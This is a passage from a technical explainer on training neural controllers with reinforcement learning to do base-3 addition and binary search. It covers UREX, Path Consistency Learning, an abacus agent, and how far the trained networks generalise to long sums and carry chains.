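| Carry | no direct teaching, but a forgotten carry caused a digit error that backpropagation could trace |
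| Route over the grid | reward |
| When to write and when to wait | reward |
| Progress to longer sums | the curriculum, and the count of remaining symbols |
| Whether the controller has a memory | the researchers' choice for each task |

The controller therefore learned from reward where to move and when. In two-number addition, this is a short cycle of moves that repeats in each column. It learned the arithmetic mainly from being taught which digits to write, and the grid meant it didn't have to work out how to match up the columns. This is a smaller achievement than learning all of addition from reward, but it isn't trivial, because the controller had to learn moving and writing together. Being taught the digits doesn't help if it looks at the wrong cells, and its moves earn no reward until it can write the right digits.

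The REINFORCE system had received similar teaching for its symbols but less help from its environment, because it had to manage a separate memory and its single tape did not line up the columns as the grid did. It failed at base-3 addition, while the later controllers succeeded in base 10. This does not show that Q-learning is better than REINFORCE, because the interface, the reward and the controller also differed. Comparisons with other systems of the period are difficult for the same reason. When a reviewer asked for such comparisons, the Facebook team noted that each model is tied to its interface, and that a network built around a stack can't run on a grid.

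The team also considered training the written symbols by reward. This would have made the environment stable, because the value of a move would no longer have depended on a separate learning process. They decided against it because they would have lost the reliable signal from the correct digits. A year later, Nachum and colleagues trained both the moves and the written digits from reward alone.

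## Addition learned from one reward per episode

Nachum and colleagues, three researchers at Google Brain, called their method of training from episodic reward UREX, short for "under-appreciated reward exploration". To their knowledge, nobody had previously solved multi-digit addition by reinforcement learning from reward alone. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.)

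### The ReversedAddition task

The task comes from OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments that Zaremba helped to write. Its algorithmic tasks are versions of the Facebook team's grid tasks. Gym removed them in version 0.20.0, but they are still available in a separate package, *gym-algorithmic*.

In ReversedAddition, two base-3 numbers stand one above the other on a grid with two rows and n columns, with the lowest digits on the left. The controller starts in the top left corner and sees one digit at a time, or a blank if it has moved off the grid. At each step it chooses a direction (left, right, up or down), whether to write, and one of three symbols. *rl agents*, a web page of Gym environment specifications, lists the same options. They make 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, but only 16 differ in their effect because the chosen symbol doesn't matter when the controller doesn't write.

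The fastest route is again the winding path with two steps per column, and the controller can write each digit of the sum in the same action that moves it to the next column. Adding 33-digit numbers this way takes 66 steps, plus one if there is a final carry to write.

| Event | Reward | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct digit written | +1 | the attempt continues |
| Wrong digit written | −0.5 | the attempt ends |
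| Too many steps | −1 | the attempt ends |

An attempt also ends when the answer is complete, according to *Class AlgorithmicEnv*, the documentation of a JavaScript version of these tasks. In the earlier example, 201 + 112 = 1020, the controller must write 0, 2, 0 and 1 in that order, for a total reward of 4. If it forgets to carry, it writes 0 and then an incorrect 1, and the attempt ends with a total of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

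Gym gives out these rewards step by step, but Nachum and colleagues withheld them until the end of the attempt and gave the network only the sum. The sum still reflects partial credit, since a total of 4.5 can only mean five correct digits followed by a wrong one. However, it carries far less information than the correct answer would. A 33-digit answer in base 3 contains about 52 bits, while the total reward has fewer than 70 possible values, or about six bits.

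Nachum and colleagues motivated this setting with problems for which people can check an answer without knowing how to find it. For example, someone who can't sort a list can still measure how well sorted it is. The reward for addition requires more than this, because the environment needs the correct sum to give a point for each correct digit. A checker that only accepted or rejected finished answers would have helped the network far less.

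### What a guess is worth

Suppose the reward were all-or-nothing and the sum had 33 digits. Guessing each digit blindly would get them all right with probability (1/3)³³, or about 2 chances in 10¹⁶. Nachum and colleagues let training on addition run for up to 50,000 updates of 400 attempts each, or 20 million attempts in total. The chance of even one success in that many blind attempts is about four in a billion. Without a success, every finished attempt would score the same, and the network would have nothing to learn from.

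Partial credit changes this, because a guesser gets the first digit right a third of the time and the first two right a ninth of the time. Out of 400 attempts at long sums, about 267 will score −0.5, 89 will score 0.5, 30 will score 1.5 and the remaining 15 or so will score more. These differences come from luck at first, but the network can learn from them. The average rewards for some simple behaviours show how much it can gain.

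| Behaviour on a 33-digit sum | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Never writes | −1 |
| Guesses every digit | 0 |
| Adds each column but ignores carries | 2.5 |
| Adds correctly | 33 or slightly more |

In base 3, three of the nine digit pairs produce a carry, so a controller that ignores carries continues past each column without error with probability 2/3 and gets three digits right on average. The wrong digit that follows subtracts half a point, which gives the figure of 2.5. A controller can therefore score well above the guesser before it learns anything about carrying.

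The controller cannot learn to add by reading only one digit per column, though. If the unseen digit is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, then so is the last digit of the sum, whatever the upper digit is. The controller has to move down without writing, remember what it saw, and then write. If it chooses evenly among the 24 actions, it will make this first move in one attempt out of eight and follow it with the correct digit one time in six, so about eight of the 400 attempts will begin correctly. Unlike a lucky guess, which succeeds on one problem but fails on others, the correct response to a given pair of digits earns a reward every time.

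Training also followed a curriculum, starting with inputs of length two and lengthening them, up to 33, whenever the network came close to the maximum reward. Short inputs help less at the very start, when the network's first error ends even a long sum after a column or two. They help more as the network improves, because the method credits the total reward to every action in the attempt. About four actions share that credit in a two-digit sum, compared with 66 in a 33-digit sum, where the benefit of handling one carry correctly is hard to detect amid the variation in reward from the other columns. Short sums also let the network train on the end of the input, where it must write the last carry.

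### REINFORCE with a bonus for randomness

UREX modifies REINFORCE, which Zaremba and Sutskever had used for moves in 2015, and applies it to whole attempts. Let h be the hidden problem (the two numbers) and a the complete sequence of actions. The probability π(a | h) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to each action. The reward r(a | h) is the total reward at the end of the attempt.

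A network that only maximises its average reward tends to settle too early on a mediocre policy. In 1991 Williams and Peng therefore added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. For one problem, the network then maximises

O = Σₐ π(a | h) · [r(a | h) − τ log π(a | h)].

The constant τ, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. At τ = 0 this is ordinary REINFORCE. Since the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, the direction of steepest improvement is

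∇O = Σₐ π(a | h) · ∇ log π(a | h) · [r(a | h) − τ log π(a | h) − τ].

The last −τ has no effect on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The whole sum is too large to compute, with about 10⁹¹ sequences for 66 steps, so the researchers estimated it by averaging over K attempts by the network at each of N problems. As a baseline, they subtracted the mean over the K attempts at the same problem, which served the same purpose as Zaremba and Sutskever's second LSTM.

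The policy that maximises O has a simple form:

π*(a | h) = exp(r(a | h)/τ) / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At τ = 0.1, this ideal policy makes a sequence with one more correct digit e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. To see why it is the best one, solve the formula for r and insert the result into O, which gives

O = τ log Z(h) − τ · D(π ‖ π*).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Z(h) doesn't depend on the network, so maximising O means bringing π as close to π* as possible by this measure.

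### The two directions of KL divergence

D(π ‖ π*) and D(π* ‖ π) are different quantities, though both are zero only when π equals π*. Suppose two routes over the grid earn the same reward and all others earn far less, so π* gives each of the two a probability of one half. Suppose also that the network now almost never takes one of them.

| Probability left for the abandoned route | D(π ‖ π*) | D(π* ‖ π) |
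|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 6.2 |

If the network almost stops taking a good route, D(π ‖ π*) hardly changes, because it averages over what the network does. D(π* ‖ π) averages over what the ideal policy would do, so it grows without limit as the network's probability of taking that route approaches zero. Losing the route is harmless if the remaining one is equally good. But a network that has settled into adding without carries also rarely produces the sequences in which it carries, and those earn much more reward.

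Earlier in 2016, Norouzi, Schuurmans and others had trained networks with D(π* ‖ π) on supervised tasks. There they could draw examples from π*, because they knew the correct outputs. In reinforcement learning nobody knows the reward of a sequence before trying it. Nachum and colleagues got around this with importance sampling: they drew attempts from the network's own policy and gave more weight to those that π* would have produced more often. The weight of attempt k is proportional to π*/π, so that

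wₖ = exp(rₖ/τ − log πₖ).

Dividing each weight by the sum of all K weights for the same problem makes the unknown Z(h) cancel out.

### How UREX divides its attention

In an example with τ = 0.1, the network makes two attempts at the same problem. It assigns a log-probability of −2 to attempt A (a chance of about 14%) and −6 to attempt B (about 0.25%).

| Attempt | Log-probability | Share of weight, equal rewards | Share of weight, A has one more correct digit |
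|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2% | 99.8% |
| B | −6 | 98% | 0.2% |

With equal rewards, B's weight is e⁴, or about 55, times as large as A's. B did just as well as A even though the network gave it a much lower probability, which is what Nachum and colleagues mean by "under-appreciated". One extra correct digit multiplies a weight by e¹⁰, which more than makes up for this difference in probability. When two attempts have the same score, the less likely one therefore gets more weight. When the less likely attempt has one fewer correct digit, it gets more weight only if the log-probabilities differ by more than 10.

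Training with these weights alone did not always work. Early on, when the policy is still far from π*, the weights vary so much that ten attempts give a poor estimate. So Nachum and colleagues added the ordinary reward term, dropped the entropy bonus, and arrived at the UREX update:

∇O ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | hₙ) · [(rₖ − r̄)/K + τ · wₖ / Σⱼ wⱼ],

where r̄ is the mean reward of the K attempts at problem n. They used K = 10 and τ = 0.1, which makes the two terms easy to compare. An attempt that scores one digit above the mean gets 0.1 from the reward term. The weights add up to 1, so all ten attempts together share 0.1 from the other term. If all ten score the same, the reward term is zero and most of the remaining 0.1 goes to the least likely of them.

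Like UREX, the entropy bonus favours unlikely attempts through the quantity r − τ log π. UREX divides this quantity by τ and exponentiates it, which concentrates the weight on the best few attempts, and it keeps the total weight fixed, whereas the entropy bonus has no such limit. At τ = 0.1, a network that chooses evenly among 24 actions receives a bonus of 0.1 × ln 24, or about 0.32, at every step, so three aimless steps add almost as much as a correct digit. This fits the results for copying, which REINFORCE with the bonus learned in 90% of runs at τ = 0.01 and in 3% at τ = 0.1. A small τ avoids the problem but encourages little exploration.

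The policy that maximises the UREX objective, with probabilities constrained to sum to 1, is τπ*(a)/(α − r(a)), where the constant α is larger than any reward. The denominator shrinks as the reward rises, so this policy concentrates on the best sequences even more than π* does. The exploration also fades by itself. In two successful runs, the variance of the weights started high and fell almost to zero as the network approached its final policy.

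UREX cannot credit a sequence that the network never samples. If one of ten attempts is good, UREX makes that sequence much more likely to occur again, but its first appearance still depends on chance, partial credit and short inputs.

Nachum and colleagues also built a single-step task to test exploration separately from memory and long sequences. The learner picks one of 10,000 actions. Each action's reward is the eighth power of a random number between 0 and 1, so only about 130 actions give a reward above 0.9. The policy has 30 parameters, so it can't set each action's probability independently. UREX got a higher average reward than entropy-regularised REINFORCE over 100 experiments, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on anything particular to addition.

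### Success rates

The controller was a single LSTM layer with 128 units that took as input the digit in view and its own previous action. Each update used ten attempts at each of 40 problems. For each method, the researchers tried three learning rates, which set how far each update changes the weights, and four limits on update size. They ran each of the twelve combinations from five random starts, for a total of 60 runs per method. They tested REINFORCE at four temperatures and UREX only at 0.1. They otherwise treated the two methods identically, and the programs differed by a few lines.

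For comparison, they trained the same network with Q-learning, after a separate search for good settings. Q-learning had an advantage over the other two methods because it received each reward immediately after the action that earned it.

| Task | REINFORCE with entropy bonus, 60 runs | UREX, 60 runs | Q-learning, best settings | REINFORCE with entropy bonus, best settings | UREX, best settings |
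|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 75% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| DuplicatedInput | 73% | 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| RepeatCopy | 12% | 18% | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Reverse | 10% | 17% | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| ReversedAddition | 1.6% | 30% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The percentages for REINFORCE are from its best temperature on each task. In Gym, DuplicatedInput repeats every symbol twice, and RepeatCopy requires outputting the sequence forwards, backwards and forwards again. The researchers added their own binary search task, on which UREX also did best.

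The gap between UREX and REINFORCE on addition is too large to be due to chance. UREX succeeded in 18 of 60 runs, while REINFORCE succeeded in 1 of 60 at its best temperature and in none of the 180 runs at the other three. UREX's figure of 5 out of 5 slightly overstates its reliability, because it comes from the best of twelve settings. The four settings with the smallest learning rate all did fairly well, with 14 successes in 20 runs. If each of those runs had a 70% chance of success, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of the four settings succeeded in all five runs. So 70% is a better estimate of UREX's reliability with a suitable learning rate. It succeeded in 4 of 20 runs at the middle rate and in none at the largest.

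The only successful REINFORCE run on addition also used the smallest learning rate tested, so an even smaller rate might have helped either method. On copying, by contrast, UREX did worse than REINFORCE because it failed in 12 of 20 runs at the smallest rate. Those runs stopped after 2,000 updates, compared with 50,000 for addition, and may have been learning too slowly to finish, although the researchers found that longer training did not help in general.

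"Success" here means that the average reward over 100 attempts reached Gym's threshold for the task. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper that introduced the library, acknowledges that such thresholds are ad hoc, and passing one does not require perfect addition. The average reward at the end of training is more informative. It was 30.2 for UREX over its five runs at the best settings, 8.7 for REINFORCE and 1.1 for Q-learning. A score of 30.2 is close to the maximum for inputs of at most 33 digits. If the one successful REINFORCE run scored about 30, the other four averaged little more than 3.

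Q-learning failed in Gym, although the Facebook team had used it successfully the year before. That team had taught the digits with backpropagation, whereas in Gym Q-learning had to find them by trial and error as well. The implementations also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Nachum and colleagues blamed Q-learning's random exploratory actions, because a single one can ruin a long attempt. If each step had a 5% chance of being random, only about 3% of attempts at a 33-digit sum would complete all 66 steps without a random action.

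Gym also offers ReversedAddition3, which has three numbers to add. The researchers left it out because none of the methods made much progress on it. The set of actions is the same, but the controller must read two digits without writing anything before it reaches the third and can work out their sum. An untrained controller begins correctly about once in 384 attempts, compared with once in 48 for two numbers. A small extra step can thus make an algorithm too hard to learn when the learner has to discover the first useful steps by chance.

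The successful networks learned more than the controllers of 2015, with less guidance. They also had to discover the single-digit sums and the carry from reward, though the grid, the starting position and the curriculum still helped them. An attempt ended at the first wrong digit, so the networks got no practice at recovering from mistakes and no reward for it.

### Path Consistency Learning

Later work on such tasks mostly gave the learner more feedback. In *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) returned to the Gym tasks with an LSTM of the same size and the same 400 attempts per update. Their new method, Path Consistency Learning (PCL), received a reward after each correct digit, so its results do not extend the finding that episodic reward is enough for addition.

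PCL trains a policy π together with a value V(s), an estimate of all the reward still to come from situation s, including the entropy bonus. For the best policy, every step from s to s′ with reward r satisfies

V(s) − γV(s′) = r − τ log π(a | s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The left side is the value that the step uses up, and the right side is what it earns. The equation holds for bad actions as well as good ones, because an action that leads to a poor situation has a correspondingly low probability. Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse: a policy and a value that satisfy the equation for every situation and every action are the best possible.

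Adding up the equation over several steps makes the values in between cancel. With γ = 1, d steps give

V(s₁) − V(s_d₊₁) = Σᵢ [rᵢ − τ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)].

Over a complete attempt this becomes the formula for π* from 2016, with V(s₁) in the place of τ log Z.

Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides over stretches of ten steps. Suppose the network estimates a value of 20 before a stretch and 15 after it, and the actions in between earn six points and have a total log-probability of −2. At τ = 0.1 the right side is 6.2 and the left side is 5. The stretch went better than the value estimates predicted, so training makes those actions more likely, raises the first value and lowers the second.

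REINFORCE needs fresh attempts for each update because its formula averages over the current policy's actions. The PCL equation has to hold for any sequence of actions, whichever policy chose them, so PCL can also learn from old attempts. It kept up to 100,000 of them in a replay buffer and sampled the more successful ones more often. On a task like addition, where good attempts are rare at first, the network can therefore learn from each one many times.

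The researchers compared PCL with a form of Q-learning that also reused old attempts and with A3C, which combines a policy with a value estimate but learns only from new attempts. They plotted each method's average reward over five runs at its best settings, but did not count how many runs solved each task. PCL and A3C were hard to tell apart on copying, reversal and RepeatCopy, but PCL did clearly better on two-number addition and two harder variants. Q-learning did worse than PCL on every task.

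The two harder variants were ReversedAddition3, which the 2016 experiments had left out, and Hard ReversedAddition, which was two-number addition without the curriculum. PCL's lead on Hard ReversedAddition shows that reward for each digit gives a learner a useful learning signal even when it meets long sums from the start, as the guesser's scores suggest. Average curves can't show whether any single network learned to add three numbers reliably.

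For the hardest tasks, the researchers then added ten expert attempts to the replay buffer, never discarded them, and always gave them the highest priority. Performance improved greatly. Ten attempts are few compared with the 400 new ones per update, but they contain a lot of information about addition. The base-3 table has 18 entries, apart from those for the end of the input, and ten sums of ten digits each would usually include all of them, along with the correct route. A network trained this way has seen the whole procedure carried out, so its success is weaker evidence of what can be learned from reward.

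### An abacus with a reward for each action

Petruzzellis, Chen and Testolin (2023), in *Learning to solve arithmetic problems with a virtual abacus*, studied how much guidance an agent trained by reward needs to learn addition and subtraction. Their agent is a feed-forward network with no recurrent memory. It receives its last three observations and keeps the running total on a simulated abacus with ten columns in base 5.

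The agent receives the number to add one digit at a time and slides the abacus beads in the column under its "operating finger". If the column overflows, the agent moves right and adds 1 to the next column, repeating this until there is no carry. A movable "signpost" marks the column it must return to. The agent sees only two columns at a time. The LSTM had to hold a carry in its hidden state, but this agent can add the carry immediately and leave the result on the abacus.

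Petruzzellis and colleagues wrote down a correct procedure and based the rewards on it.

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Any action | −0.05 |
| Moving the finger towards or away from the procedure's next position | +0.10 or −0.10 |
| Moving the signpost correctly | +1 |
| Sliding the beads correctly | +1 |
| Submitting a correct partial result | +1 |
| Getting the signpost, the beads or the submission wrong | −1, and the attempt ends |

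This is much closer to teaching the steps than the Gym task, where a controller could take any route and wait as long as the step limit allowed. The program also blocked illegal or useless actions. Training used numbers of one to six digits and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy method. Q-learning was extremely slow with every version of the reward.

The team removed parts of the reward to find out which ones the agent needed, and recorded the longest series of correct operations during training.

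| Reward | Longest series of correct operations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 515 |
| Without rewards for moving the finger | 1,145 |
| Without rewards for the finger or the signpost | 773 |

All three versions reached almost perfect accuracy on the trained lengths. The agent learned faster, and had its longest series, when it had to find its own route to the next column. The length of the longest series depends a lot on luck, so the exact ranking may not mean much, but the agent evidently didn't need the detailed guidance for the finger. When the team also removed the reward for correct bead movements, learning nearly stopped, even though the agent was still rewarded for each correct partial result. The smallest set of rewards that worked in a reasonable time included immediate feedback on every change to the total.

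The agents differed too much for this to contradict the 2016 result, in which a network learned from one reward per episode. The abacus agent had no recurrent memory, it used a different set of actions, and its task included subtraction. Petruzzellis and colleagues suggested that a recurrent network might need less supervision.

To test longer numbers, the team extended the abacus to 20 columns and used the agent that had trained without rewards for the finger. It made 601 errors in 100,000 operations on 16-digit numbers, which were well over twice as long as those it had trained on. This 0.6% error rate is low, but it had grown with the length of the numbers, so the agent had not learned an exact rule.

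A third of the errors occurred in simple one-digit operations, and 55% involved a carry or the signpost move that goes with one. Most errors were in the second column. From the third column onwards, their frequency rose and fell in a regular cycle, which the team attributed to the markers on the abacus. To help the agent find its way, each column had a marker with one of three values, repeating along the abacus. An agent trained on six-digit numbers had therefore already encountered every marker value in a 16-digit number, but a weakness at one value could cause errors in every third column.

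## What the reward-trained agents had learned: long additions and binary search

After training, Nachum and colleagues tested their addition networks on longer and longer numbers. At each length they gave a network 100 random sums, and they stopped as soon as it got one wrong. During training the controller had sampled its actions from its policy, but in the tests it always took the most likely action, so a long sum could not fail because of an unlucky sample. They ran the same tests on Copy and DuplicatedInput. The table gives the number of runs, out of 60 per method, that made no mistake up to each length.

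| Length | Addition, UREX | Addition, REINFORCE | Copy, UREX | Copy, REINFORCE | DuplicatedInput, UREX | DuplicatedInput, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 1 | 45 | 54 | 60 | 44 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 45 | 51 | 56 | 36 |
| 500 | 5 | 0 | 22 | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 17 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Longest, any run | 2,000 | 38 | 1,326 | 1,126 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

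Training inputs had at most 33 digits, so only the first row covers lengths within the training range. In all six columns, the number in that row equals the number of runs that had passed Gym's threshold. The threshold allows some mistakes, but the networks that reached it were apparently correct on 30-digit inputs once they stopped acting at random.

### An early drop and a plateau

Twelve of the successful addition networks, or two thirds, failed between 30 and 100 digits. One more failed before 500, and none failed after that. A network that got one sum in 100 wrong at 40 digits counted as a failure, just like one that got every sum wrong, so some of the twelve may have been nearly perfect adders.

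A rough calculation, which is not in the 2016 paper, helps to interpret the plateau. A network that gets one column in 10,000 wrong, at random, would pass the test at 30 digits (3,000 columns) about 74% of the time, the test at 100 digits 37% of the time, and the test at 500 digits less than 1% of the time. If error rates varied smoothly from one network to the next, a few more networks should fail at each increase in length. Yet only one of the six networks that passed at 100 digits failed at 2,000, where the test has 20 times as many columns. The other five therefore look like a separate group rather than just the luckier end of a continuous range, though six networks are few to judge by.

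Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, describe how such a separate group could arise. They trained recurrent networks on parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string so far is odd or even. Like column addition, parity needs two states. They treated each distinct hidden state as a state of an automaton and followed the automaton through training. At first the network memorised, giving every training string its own state. Then states began to merge. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on all future outputs, so no merger lost anything the task required. Once every transition led back to an existing state, the automaton was finite and the network's behaviour was fixed for strings of any length. The error dropped at all lengths at once, and a network trained on strings of up to ten symbols was right on strings of 10,000. With too little training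 data or too large initial weights, the states did not merge, and the network fitted the training strings but did no better than chance on long ones.

This all-or-nothing pattern resembles the plateau for addition. But the parity networks were trained with supervision on every short string, and nobody has extracted automata from the 2016 networks to check whether five of them had merged their states.

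The same account does not easily explain the results on Copy. Copying with a movable head is simpler than addition, since the controller needs only a single state to write the symbol it sees and move right. The successful Copy runs stayed accurate to greater lengths at first than the addition runs, with all 45 UREX networks still perfect at 100 digits. The number of perfect networks then fell steadily, reaching zero at 2,000 digits.

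Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied a similar decline in recurrent language models. They propose that a model fails on long inputs when its hidden state takes values it never took in training. In one model, Mamba-2, the spread of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, the length of the training texts. They then trained such models for 500 more steps, starting each text from the final state of another text. After this, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000.

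If that explanation carries over to LSTMs, copying could be more fragile than addition, even though it is simpler. Copying doesn't depend on the hidden state, so reward does little to keep that state within bounds until a slow drift upsets the output. When adding, a network needs the carry to get the right digit in every column, so it can only succeed if it keeps its carry states distinct. This is a conjecture, and the amount of training also differed, with 2,000 updates for the Copy runs and 50,000 for the addition runs. The longer training could have helped or hurt, because the parity networks merged their states only late in training, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that longer training made models worse on long texts.

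### Five of 60, five of 18 or two of five

Nachum and colleagues report that five of the 60 UREX networks (8%) added 2,000-digit numbers without an observed mistake, as did two of the five (40%) trained with the best settings. The 40% figure is less reliable. The researchers chose those settings because all five runs had passed the threshold, and with only five runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

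One example is enough to show that episodic reward can produce such a network, so picking the best runs does no harm to that claim. The selection matters a great deal to anyone trying to repeat the result, because five of the 18 networks that passed in training (28%) remained accurate at 2,000 digits. Those five could not have been identified from their training rewards, since all 18 had passed and were perfect at 30 digits. Finding them required a further test on long sums whose answers were already known.

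### What 100 correct sums rule out

A network that gets 100 random sums of a given length right may still fail on others of that length. If its true failure rate were 3%, it would get all 100 right with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 100 correct answers, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate at that length is below about 3%. This calculation and the ones on carries that follow are not from the 2016 paper, and use only elementary probability and the rules of base-3 addition.

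Choosing the survivors from many candidates makes it more likely that one passed a test by chance. If 18 networks each failed on 3% of sums, about one would pass a test of 100 sums. But the same network would have to pass by chance again at every further length, and it would pass all four tests from 100 to 2,000 digits only about once in 200,000 tries. The table's maxima of 38, 1,126 and 1,326 digits show that the researchers also tested lengths in between, so the five survivors probably got far more than 400 sums right.

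The test is stricter for single columns, because one hundred sums of 2,000 digits contain 200,000 of them. A network that got them all right probably makes a mistake in fewer than one or two ordinary columns per 100,000. But random sums hardly ever contain a carry that has to travel a long way, so this bound is little evidence of how well the network handles one.

### How far random carries travel

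The nine possible pairs of base-3 digits fall into three equal groups.

| Sum of the two digits | Effect on the carry | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | no carry leaves the column, whatever arrived | 1/3 |
| 2 | the column passes on whatever arrived | 1/3 |
| 3 or 4 | a carry leaves the column, whatever arrived | 1/3 |

A carry starts in a given column with probability 1/3, and each further column passes it on with probability 1/3. The chance that a carry starts there and then travels through at least k more columns is therefore (1/3)ᵏ⁺¹. Multiplying this by the number of columns gives the expected number of such carries. The table's training figures are overestimates because they are calculated as if each of the 50,000 updates used 40 sums of 33 digits and the network finished every sum.

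| Further columns the carry travels | Expected in 100 sums of 2,000 digits | Expected in training, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 22,000 | 7.3 million |
| 5 or more | 274 | 91,000 |
| 10 or more | 1.1 | 373 |
| 20 or more | 0.00002 | 0.006 |

About one carry in the entire 2,000-digit test travels ten or more further columns, and almost none travels 20. A network that lost every carry after its eleventh further column would still pass the test almost nine times in ten, but it would get 222…2 + 1 wrong whenever the string of 2s had more than a dozen digits.

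Longer random sums are hardly a better test of long carries. *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition* (2002) proves that the longest carry chain in a random binary sum of n digits grows only as log₂ n, so doubling the length adds one column to it. In base 3, adding a column requires tripling the length. A typical 33-digit sum has a longest chain of about three columns, counting the one where the carry starts, and a typical 2,000-digit sum has one of about seven. The training sums may have included longer carries than the test sums did. The test mostly measured whether the controller could repeat its cycle of moves for 4,000 steps without its hidden state drifting.

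Random sums can contain long rows of carries, but these usually consist of several shorter chains, which are easier to handle. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) defines a chain as one column that creates a carry and the columns to its left that only pass it on. In its example, the binary sum 0101 + 1111, all four columns produce a carry, but they form two chains of two because the third column from the right creates its own carry. The 200,000 columns of the base-3 test should contain a row of about 26 carries. About half the columns in such a row create their own carry, so a network that remembers only the last few columns will usually add the row correctly.

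### Why a long carry may still be easy

The random tests can't show that the five networks handle long carries, but there is good reason to think they might. The controller works through one column at a time, so if it returns to exactly the same "carry 1" state after each column that passes a carry on, carrying through 500 columns is no harder than carrying through two.

The controller in the Gym task takes two steps per column regardless of the carry, but a long carry can take more steps in other networks. *NCPU* (2026) describes one that holds all the digits at once, with each part of the network exchanging signals with its neighbours. The carry moves as a wave from the lowest bit to the highest. An output bit settled after six to nine steps without a carry, and after 33 to 35 at the end of a chain of eight bits. A long chain can therefore take more time than is available.

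The argument depends on the stability of the carry state, and random sums are a weak test of it. Two thirds of all columns set the carry regardless of its previous value, so the network rarely has to hold a carry for long, and any drift in the hidden state is usually reset within a column or two. In a long chain of columns that only pass the carry along, nothing resets the state, so drift can accumulate. The parity result shows that a trained recurrent network can hold one bit for thousands of steps, since no symbol in parity resets the state. Whether the addition networks learned to do this is an open question.

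Sums built for the purpose could answer it:

- One column that creates a carry, followed by 10, 20, 50 or 500 that pass it on. The passing columns should mix 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0, because a network might handle a uniform row such as 222…2 + 1 and lose the carry in a mixed one.
- The same passing columns with no carry arriving. The answer is then a row of 2s, and a network that drifts towards "carry 1" will begin to write 0s.
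- The same chain near the start of a 2,000-digit sum and near its end. If only the late chain fails, the trouble lies in the number of steps so far and not in the carry.

It also helps to sort the results by the length of the carry chain. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) did this for a model that computes n/2 for even numbers and 3n + 1 for odd ones. On odd inputs in bases 8 and 16, accuracy fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew, and input length was a poor guide to difficulty. For addition, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, had already found Neural GPUs, a different type of network, that were nearly perfect on long random sums but failed on long carries.

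Inspecting the networks' internals would add a different kind of evidence. One could compare the hidden state after 5, 50 and 500 passing columns to see whether it stays in one place, and also switch off single units. In one of the models in *NCPU*, removing one channel left 90% of additions without a carry correct, but only 18% of additions with a carry chain of three or more bits. Finding a unit with the same effect in an LSTM would show where the LSTM keeps the carry.

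Until somebody runs such tests, the five networks are good evidence for the second of the five claims, correctness on a sample of longer sums. Nobody has proved that any of the networks is correct on every input.

### Binary search with three registers

Nachum and colleagues also designed a task that, unlike addition, rewarded speed. The controller has to find the position of a number x in an ascending list of n distinct numbers, without seeing the list or x. It has three registers, which start at n, 0 and 0, and four kinds of action.

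| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| INC(i) | adds 1 to register i |
| DIV(i) | halves register i |
| AVG(i) | replaces register i with the average of the other two |
| CMP(i) | compares x with the number at the position in register i |

The search ends when a comparison finds x. In the published example, the controller's only input from the environment is the outcome of its comparisons, so it has to remember what it has put in each register.

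If the controller finds x at step t, it receives

10 · (1 − t/(2n + 1)),

and if it hasn't found x after 2n + 1 steps it receives nothing. Linear search alternates INC and CMP, which costs two actions per position and about n actions on average, for an average reward of 5. Binary search keeps a lower and an upper bound in two registers, puts their average in the third and compares. Each such pair of actions halves the range, so it needs at most 2 log₂ n + 1 steps. For lists of 32 to 512 numbers its average reward is above 9.55. The researchers set the pass mark at 9.

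On binary search, UREX passed in 12 of 60 runs, while REINFORCE with the entropy bonus passed in one of 60 at its best temperature. All 12 UREX successes came at the middle learning rate, whereas the smallest had worked best for addition. With the best settings for each method, four of five UREX runs passed, compared with one REINFORCE run and no Q-learning runs. The average rewards were 9.1 for UREX, 8.6 for REINFORCE and 5.2 for Q-learning. Linear search would get about the same reward as Q-learning.

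None of the networks had learned proper binary search. Those that passed began by halving the range and then went through the remaining positions one by one.

### A search in 32 actions

The published example has a list of 512 numbers with x at position 100.

| Actions | Positions compared | Positions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 256 | 256 |
| 3–5 | 128 | 128 |
| 6–8 | 64 | 63 |
| 9–10 | 96 | 31 |
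| 11–12 | 112 | 15 |
| 13–19 | 112 again, 94, 111 | 14 |
| 20–32 | 95, 96, 97, 98, 99, 100 | found |

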